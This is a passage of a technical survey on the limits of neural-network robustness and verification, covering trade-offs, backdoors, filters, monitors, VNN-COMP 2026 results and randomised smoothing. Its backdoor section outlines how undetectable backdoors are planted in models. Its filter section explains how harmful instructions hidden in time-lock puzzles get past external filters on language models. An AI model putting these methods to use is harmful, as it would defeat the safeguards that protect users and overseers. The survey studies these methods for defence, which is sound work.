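*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that on some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In a version of the paper's example, each input has one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue is a noisy number that leans towards the right answer by 0.03 standard deviations. Averaging the weak clues gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 standard deviations makes them all lean towards the wrong answer.

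Any classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of the cases where the strong clue misleads, so it must follow the weak clues at least 80% of the time when the two kinds conflict. The attacker can create this conflict in every ordinary case, which cuts accuracy to 19% or less. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without the attack.

The main rebuttal is that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the invented data, where the attack works because it turns inputs of one class into convincing inputs of the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart differently labelled images are in standard collections. In one collection of small colour photographs, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two such images was about 0.2, while researchers usually test robustness at a radius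 of about 0.03. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images therefore exists in principle.

Current training methods may fail to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even if one exists. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that standard image datasets contain many patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes can reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using these patterns. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore seems to come from today's methods and data more than from the nature of images.

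*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for two bell-shaped classes in d dimensions, robust learning can need roughly √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, the centre of one class is +1 or −1 in each, the other class has the opposite signs, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner that uses a single example as its estimate of the centre will classify over 99.9% of new inputs correctly, because the errors in its 10,000 estimated numbers mostly cancel out. An attacker can make those errors add up instead, and can cause a misclassification by shifting each number in the input by only about 0.25. If the learner averages 100 examples, the attacker needs a shift of about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1 that any classifier could withstand.

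In their experiments on images, Schmidt and colleagues also found that robust accuracy took significantly more data than standard accuracy. The size of this gap depends on the data. If every pixel is pure black or white, rounding each pixel removes small changes and the theoretical gap disappears. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes an earlier proof that more data can make robust models fall further behind standard ones.

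*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) examines how large a model must be to be robust. It gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, L must be at least √(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

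The proof uses the fact that a smooth function of many variables stays close to its average for almost all inputs. Any one such function has almost no chance of matching random noise in the labels, and that chance shrinks exponentially with nd/L². The model therefore needs enough parameters to represent an enormous number of functions. With n = 60,000 digit images of d = 784 pixels, a model with 60,000 parameters could fit the noise, but L would be about 28. Reducing L to about 1 would require 47 million parameters.

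These figures only show how the bound scales. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the law to a wider family of distributions and calculates explicit constants for the original version. With those constants, a statement at 99% confidence about a model that fits 0.1 below the noise level requires over 3 million examples, about 50 times as many as in the digit collection. The law also assumes that the data are spread much as they are in the geometric argument. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes that assumption, but the bound then falls to √(n/p), which no longer grows with dimension. The law does not apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise.

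### The difficulty of checking a network

Even when a trained network is robust, proving that it is can take too long. Most verification research deals with ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero after each layer. Li and colleagues report that exact verification of these networks is NP-complete. An exact method that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but that belief, written P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

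The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose the puzzle has k conditions of the form "a or b or c", where each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit can compute this maximum. The results for all the conditions add up to k only if every condition holds, and a few more units can check that each input is 0 or 1. A verifier that proves the total never reaches k has therefore proved that the puzzle has no solution.

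A verifier could instead certify a smaller radius than the true one. But Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no fast method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius on every network. For example, if a network can withstand changes of up to 0.1, a fast verifier is not guaranteed in general to certify 0.001.

Both results concern the worst case. A network built from a logic puzzle is quite unlike one trained to read digits, and practical verifiers prove or disprove many properties of trained networks.

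### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

An attacker who trains a network can plant a backdoor in it, a hidden mechanism that lets the attacker control the network's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

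Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier, which activates the backdoor when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor, though inspecting the parameters might reveal the checker.

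Another construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects every parameter. It applies to a type of network with one hidden layer whose first-layer parameters are random numbers. The company runs the standard training program on the bank's own data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a faint pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret direction to any input flips the sign of every first-layer output, which flips the decision. Telling the altered numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

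New encryption standards are based on the same family of problems. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published new methods that a quantum computer could use to attack lattice encryption, which a research version of its Claude model had found. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Three papers released with the attack support the security of lattice systems.

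Undetectable backdoors also limit certificates. A sound verifier never certifies a network at a radius where the backdoor works. If a fast, sound verifier could certify a good share of honestly trained networks at that radius, it could be used to detect backdoors, which the theorem rules out. So a fast, sound verifier must fail to certify almost all honestly trained networks from that training method at that radius, however robust they are.

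Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice construction, someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's, so the honest network was not robust to begin with. Their own construction avoids this problem and works for deep networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random one that compresses the input and the later layers neither stretch nor squeeze distances too much. The trainer can take any input and produce a different one that the network treats as almost identical. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, and the trainer's only advantage is knowing where one is. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can therefore barely detect the backdoor.

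*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) presents working code for one of these backdoors, a version of the lattice construction. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that backdoors planted only by mislabelling training examples are much less secure. If a training program can learn the hidden rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same program. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this result. The defender still has to obtain examples that trigger the backdoor, and the proof does not cover attackers who write to the parameters directly.

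A customer can also try to prevent a backdoor by supplying the random numbers and demanding a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed program. This makes training considerably more expensive, and it works only if the customer is renting computers and already knows how the model should be trained.

Another option is to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo a fixed number but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each request looks random, so an attacker who corrupted the answer for x and y gains nothing. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so a majority vote over many values of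 u almost always gives the right sum.

The same approach works for a learned model if the correct answers nearly follow a suitable pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. The defender then works out the answer at one point from the model's answers at random, ordinary-looking points. Averaging over points close to the input is not enough, because the attacker can corrupt the model's answers at all of them. Nobody knows of such a pattern for tasks such as recognising faces.

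### Filters outside the model

Developers often place a separate filter in front of a language model to block harmful requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can work. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve.

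The attacker hides a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Ordinary text involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and the attacker encodes the puzzle in those choices, so the filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction.

Ball and colleagues also proved a limit for filters that check the model's answers, and this one applies even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that harm in this theorem depends only on the answer, and that the filter fails even though it also receives the prompt.

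Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in these proofs are artificial, and no theorem shows that every model has this weakness. They reply that contrived flaws in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The theorems also do not rule out some defences. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzles, but developers would then need a reason to trust the filter. If harm is easy to check, filtering answers is also easy, as with the list of permitted acne treatments.

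### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor often has to recognise out-of-distribution inputs after training only on familiar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues studied when this is possible. They called detection learnable if, with enough familiar examples, the detector's error approaches the best achievable error for every allowed kind of unfamiliar input. They proved that detection is unlearnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

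A detector trained only on familiar data can have a high worst-case error even when an accurate detector exists. Suppose familiar readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, half of the readings in use are unfamiliar, and all the unfamiliar ones fall within one of the ten unit intervals, such as 8 to 9. The best detector rejects that interval and is wrong only about the familiar readings in it, which are 5% of all readings. But the training data are the same whichever interval contains the unfamiliar readings. A detector that accepts that interval misses every unfamiliar reading, while one that rejects all ten intervals rejects every familiar reading. The detector's worst-case error is therefore at least 50%, however much familiar data it is trained on.

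Detection is easier when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, but that is not always enough to make it learnable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in a simple setting without overlap, detection is learnable only if the detector can use practically any possible rule, whereas real detectors are restricted to a limited family of rules.

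*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) loosens the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data depend on the problem, which turns several of the negative results positive. For example, if there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a detector with enough data can trace the edge of the familiar region closely enough that its boundary falls inside the gap. But an engineer who doesn't know the size of the gap can't tell when there is enough data.

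A monitor that only compares readings with written bounds avoids this problem because it doesn't have to learn what is unfamiliar, but novelty is still a problem for it.

### Which limits are absolute

The results on verification and filters show only that a bad network exists, so they rule out a method that works on every network but not a proof about a particular one. The geometric bound covers every classifier, but only for data that are spread out enough. None of these results rules out a for-all guarantee for a small network like the helicopter weight estimator.

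| Limit | What it rules out or costs | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Rules out a large radius for classifiers that make errors on widely spread data | Concentrated data; fewer errors; letting the classifier decline to answer |
| Accuracy against robustness | Rules out having both on certain data | Data whose classes are well separated |
| Undetectable backdoors | Rule out a fast test that clears any network from an untrusted trainer | Controlling the training; removal without detection |
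| External filters | Rule out a fast filter that protects every model | Outputs that are easy to check; access to the model's internals |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Rules out a learned detector for everything when inputs overlap | Written bounds; a known gap |
| Training data | Costs up to about √d times as many examples | Data that rounding can clean |
| Model size | Costs about n × d parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly | Not fitting the noise |
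| Exact verification | Costs time that can grow exponentially with network size | Small networks, or networks trained to be easy to verify |

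## Proofs about trained neural networks

A verifier can prove that a trained network has a property for every input in a set, even if the set is far too large to test. It passes a whole range of inputs through the layers at once and calculates a range that contains all the resulting outputs.

### Bounds on a tiny network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes its output y in three steps:

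- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The specification requires y to be positive whenever x₁ is within 0.1 of 1 and x₂ is within 0.1 of 0.5. At the centre of this region, y is 0.3.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Here x₁ runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6, so x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does x₁ + x₂ − 1. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The lower bound on y is then 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the upper bound is 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7. Since this range includes negative numbers, interval arithmetic cannot prove the specification.

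It fails because it combines two values that cannot occur together, the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.9, and the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.1. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each quantity as a formula in the inputs. Substituting the formulas gives y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 − 2x₂. The x₁ terms cancel, and y lies between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves the specification.

This calculation is exact only because neither ReLU switches between zero and a positive value. If x₁ varies by 0.6 instead of 0.1 while x₂ keeps its old range, the input z to each ReLU runs from −0.2 to 1.2, which includes the bend in ReLU's graph at zero. A verifier encloses the graph between two straight lines. The lower line is z, and the upper line, (6/7)(z + 0.2), joins the two ends of the graph. Using the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂ gives a lower bound of −0.07 on y.

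CROWN, a widely used method for computing linear bounds, works in essentially this way. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slope of the lower line to get the best bound, which raises it to −0.04 in this example. The true minimum of y is 0.1, so the specification holds, but linear bounds alone cannot prove it.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is zero or less, h₂ is 0, so y is at least 0.3. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive, h₂ equals that value. Since h₁ is at least x₁ − x₂, y is then at least 1.3 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. Every input falls into one of the two cases, so y is always positive.

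Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier calculates a bound, splits any case it cannot settle, and continues until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. It can split on the sign of a neuron's input, as here, or divide the range of a network input. Many tools first run an attack such as projected gradient descent, because one counterexample ends the search.

For ReLU networks, splitting on every neuron eventually proves or disproves any claim, but each split can double the number of cases, so thirty undecided neurons can produce over a billion cases. This growth reflects the NP-completeness of exact verification.

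Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that such case analysis could work on networks built for a real task. Their tool, Reluplex, extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities to handle ReLUs, splitting into cases only when necessary. They applied it to 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and turns five measurements of an encounter into scores for five pieces of advice, such as turning left. One property they checked was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took days, and some did not finish.

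### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training includes the bounds in the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. The tiny network would have a low ordinary loss at the centre of the original region, where y is 0.3, but certified training would penalise its interval bound of −0.1. Certified training could raise the bound to 0.05 by changing the constant in the last step from 0.3 to 0.45, but the network might then give a positive y for other inputs that need a negative one. Training on interval bounds alone can greatly reduce accuracy, so newer methods also include the ordinary loss on adversarial examples.

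Konstantin Kaulen, an organiser of the annual competition for verifiers, trained six image classifiers with a method of this newer kind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the results for 10,000 test images per classifier in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has larger ones in 200 classes. At a radius of 2/255, every colour value in the image can change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.

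| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

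Even networks trained for certification have certificates for only about a third of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range). Their accuracy on unaltered images is also low by modern standards.

The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks ran out of time. At 2/255, this makes it unclear which CIFAR-10 network is more robust. Depending on how many of the unsettled images are robust, the standard network's robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. A developer could therefore train a more robust network and be unable to show that it is more robust.

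### The 2026 verification competition

Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP 2026, up from the seven listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it ran out of time.

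The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The best tool in each group received 100 points and the others a proportional score, so the maximum total was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
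| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs an attack and then calculates linear bounds without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so a sophisticated verifier's advantage is mostly in finding proofs.

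The overall figure of 94% says little about any particular kind of network, because the problems were so varied. These are the winner's results on seven of the groups:

| Task | Parameters per network | Permitted inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges for five measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Mostly changes to sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
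| Sentence filter | 4,000 | A box around rewordings of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | All colour values, by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | All pixels, at five radii | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Networks from certified training | Not stated | All colour values, by 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

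Results on ACAS Xu show how much verifiers have improved since 2017. Three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winner completed many proofs in about two seconds each. The 47 refutations are also useful, because each includes a specific encounter in which a network violates its specification.

Collins Aerospace supplied the networks, which, much like the helicopter weight estimator, take a window of sensor readings and estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. One kind of specification limits how far the estimate may move when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, so proof is already practical for small networks that process measurements.

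The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its specifications are to prove. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and takes images with 150,528 colour values, but the winner proved 15 of the network's 18 specifications in under 30 seconds each. The other three took around 18 minutes each. Some of the 18 specifications let only a single pixel change, so most of the network's neurons can vary only slightly.

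The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet the winner left 77 of 200 problems unsettled. Transformers multiply input-dependent quantities together, so straight-line bounds on their behaviour are looser. The organisers of this group had also removed the easy problems and those where a strong attack found a counterexample. Because the remaining problems were hard cases, the winner's 123 out of 200 is not a certified accuracy.

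No tool proved any of the specifications for the traffic-sign networks, which store most of their parameters as +1 or −1 to save memory. The winning tool found counterexamples to 80% of the specifications.

### Proofs about whole control loops

Even if a property of a controller holds, the machine it controls may still be unsafe, because the controller's output changes the machine's state, which becomes the controller's next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools for proving properties of the controller and machine together.

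These tools start with a set of possible states, such as ranges for the positions and speeds of two cars. They calculate every command the network could give, then use equations of motion to calculate every state the machine could reach before the next command. The result becomes the starting set for the next step. Each calculation slightly overestimates the set, and over many steps the overestimates can grow until the result is useless.

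In one of the 12 tasks, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed while the car ahead brakes. For five seconds, the following car must stay back by at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does so for a range of starting positions and speeds, in about three seconds or less.

Longer or more complicated tasks were much harder. One controller balances a pole on a cart and issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times over the ten-second task. CORA was the only tool to prove its specification, and it did so after shrinking each range of starting states to 40% of its original width. For a spacecraft that must slow down as it approaches another, simulations looked safe, but no tool proved the full specification. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds. The controllers in all 12 tasks had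 at most 1,000 neurons. The tools solved essentially the same set of problems as in 2025.

Training can make a control loop easier to verify, as it does for a single network. For a robot steering around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

The result also depends on assumptions about people and timing. Several of the tools analysed VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system discussed earlier, in an encounter where one aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below. For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stayed at least 100 feet apart vertically if the pilot responded to each instruction with an intermediate acceleration. If the pilot always chose the permitted acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together, both tools found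 that the vertical separation fell below 100 feet.

In another task, a pendulum controller passed when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds, but failed when immrax, the fourth tool, modelled it as updating continuously. A proof about a control loop holds for the equations and timing in the model, so engineers need separate evidence that the real machine matches them.

### Steering between tested conditions

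Writing equations for a car's position is easy compared with writing equations for what its camera will see. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoided this problem by using a simulator to generate the images. They trained small networks to turn a camera image directly into a steering command, on a simulated highway and a simulated city road. At each of many positions along the road, they recorded one image in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined a family of images between the two:

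x(s) = clear image + s × (changed image − clear image), for s from 0 to 1

For example, a pixel with brightness 0.2 in clear weather and 0.6 in fog has brightness 0.4 at s = 0.5. The verifier had one unknown number per position, s, instead of thousands of unknown pixel values. It divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the steering command in each.

The car had 0.668 metres of room on each side of its lane and travelled at 20 miles per hour. Assuming that an error lasts 1.85 seconds, Ghalan and colleagues calculated that the car could tolerate a sustained steering error of about 0.84 degrees. They certified a network if its average steering error along the road stayed within this limit, whatever the value of s at each position.

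On the highway, the certificates matched the results of all six simulated drives in fog, at night and in low sun. Networks with a certificate stayed in their lane, and those without one left it. On the city road, the certificates matched four of six drives. In the other two, the network drove safely but did not get a certificate, because the calculation allows the fog or darkness to vary in strength from one position to the next, whereas the simulator kept it constant.

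The calculation also predicted failures at strengths that no drive had tested. For a network trained only in clear weather, the average error on the city road in low sun was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at s = 0.60. In fog, it was 0.69 times the limit at full strength and 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41. A check at full strength alone would have passed the network in both conditions.

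Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate failures to explain why the network left its lane in both conditions. But the failed drives were at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the intermediate failures cannot be the direct cause. More likely, averaging hides errors that are large in one place or that cancel out between left and right. The method also uses images from fixed positions, so it does not account for how the car's view changes as it drifts. The result is a proof about average steering commands, which is weaker than a proof that the car stays in its lane. Drives at the intermediate strengths would test the method's predictions.

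### How far proofs reach towards language models

The language task in VNN-COMP shows how large the remaining gap is. A separate language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which is shortened to 30 numbers for the competition. A tiny network then classifies the list, for instance by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the specification covers the smallest box containing the lists for a set of rewordings.

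The proofs cover only the tiny classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. Nothing guarantees that a new rewording will fall inside the box. Even so, the winner refuted 61% of the specifications.

The transformers in the competition had two or three layers. Large language models are also transformers, but they have billions of parameters, at least ten thousand times as many. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on bounds for larger GPT-type models, but the competition did not include a proof about a complete language model of practical size.

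Even with faster verifiers, a proof would need a formal specification, and nobody has a formula for "helpful medical advice". Narrower properties, such as never producing a particular string, are easier to state, but proving them for every possible prompt would still require bounding the entire model. For now, anyone who wants firm guarantees for a system built on a language model has to prove them about the ordinary software around the model. For larger image classifiers, certificates based on random noise are an alternative to exact proof.

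### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume that a network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1, because the next number the format can represent is 100,000,008.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines how rounding affects certificates based on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. In the tiny network, changing both inputs by at most r changes y by at most 2r. Since y is 0.3 at the centre, it stays positive for every r below 0.15. If rounding can lower the computed value of y by up to another 0.05, the certificate holds only for r below 0.125.

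The paper presents counterexamples to certificates from a program that uses exact arithmetic and has been formally proven correct. The certificates were valid for exact arithmetic, but the network ran in rounded arithmetic. Someone who controls the network's parameters can exploit this difference to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Rounding is therefore a concern for a customer who receives both a network and its certificate from an untrusted supplier.

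The paper also offers a solution that calculates the largest rounding error anywhere within the radius, allows for it in the certificate, and checks that no number becomes too large for the format. For an honestly trained network, the rounding error is probably small, and certificates with bounds very close to zero are most at risk.

Rounding also makes disagreements between verifiers harder to judge. Since 2026, VNN-COMP has counted a counterexample against another tool's proof only if it breaks the specification exactly on a fixed version of standard software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on other software. A proof about an aircraft component should therefore cover the arithmetic of the onboard computer.

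### Errors in verifiers

The wrong answers in the competition include false proofs and reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer partly blames the tool's result on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Such a mistake is easy to detect, because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample. A false proof is more dangerous, and the competition usually detects one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The table may therefore undercount false proofs.

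ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on small vision transformers, in about a second each, while no other tool reported more than 123. It received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. It is hard to tell which from these problems, because their designers had removed those with counterexamples that a strong attack could find. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other networks.

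Some groups of problems test the verifiers themselves. One group contains 100 logic puzzles with known solutions, converted into networks using the same idea as the NP-completeness proof. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on these problems and CORA gave one. Another group, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on this group, and α,β-CROWN gave one, which was its only wrong answer.

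A better solution is for verifiers to produce proof certificates that a separate program can check. For the wider version of the tiny network, the certificate would list the two cases for h₂ and the inequality that settles each one. The checker would only have to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the inequalities are correct. Because this check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose them, the checker could be a short program, much easier to examine than the verifier.

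Proof certificates would be particularly useful for Vibecheck, which came second with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months by having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write the code. With a certificate, users could trust the result without trusting the code or its author.

Some verifiers produce such certificates, but VNN-COMP does not yet require them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. The certificates can become very large when a proof has many cases. They also don't solve the rounding problem by themselves, because a checker can confirm a proof that holds in exact arithmetic but not for the network as it runs.

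### Whether the proof covers a real hazard

A correct proof may cover none of the input changes that matter in use. Darkness or fog, for example, changes many pixels by far more than 8/255. Ghalan and colleagues point out that increasing the radius does not help much, because a radius large enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce. A network that works well at night might still fail on those impossible images, and the verifier could not then certify it.

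Small radii cover some real disturbances, such as slight sensor noise, and attacks that make only faint changes. For other hazards, the set of inputs has to be defined by the hazard itself, as in the steering experiment. One group of problems in VNN-COMP uses images from a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another group uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 problems. A proof for this group covers only the slanted digits that the second network can generate, so someone still has to show that those digits resemble real handwriting.

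## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for a verifier, because it uses only their outputs. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all and takes the majority vote. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the network's answer to a single input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated the largest radius that such a vote can guarantee when the noise follows a bell curve.

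### From a vote to a radius

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The network gives label A to a share pA of all possible noisy copies of an image, and gives no other label to more than a share pB. An attacker then shifts the image by an ℓ2 distance r. The radius follows from working out how many votes A can lose:

1. The shift moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies but not its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap.
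2. A loses the most votes if the network gives label A only to the images that the shift makes rarest. Those images lie on the side the attacker is moving away from, so the worst possible boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the shift.
3. Only the position along the direction of the shift now matters, and along any one direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and let Φ⁻¹ be the reverse calculation. The worst boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from the original image, and the shift brings the image closer to it by r. A's share is therefore still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).
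4. By the same argument, the share of any other label is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).
5. A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ, which means that r must be less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.5 and pA is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. If pA is 0.9, R falls to 0.64. For scale, an ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness steps each.

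The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. The radius is the largest that can be proved from the vote shares alone, because for any larger shift, some network with the same vote shares would change its answer. A real network can often withstand larger shifts, but proving that would require more information about the network.

### The cost of the votes

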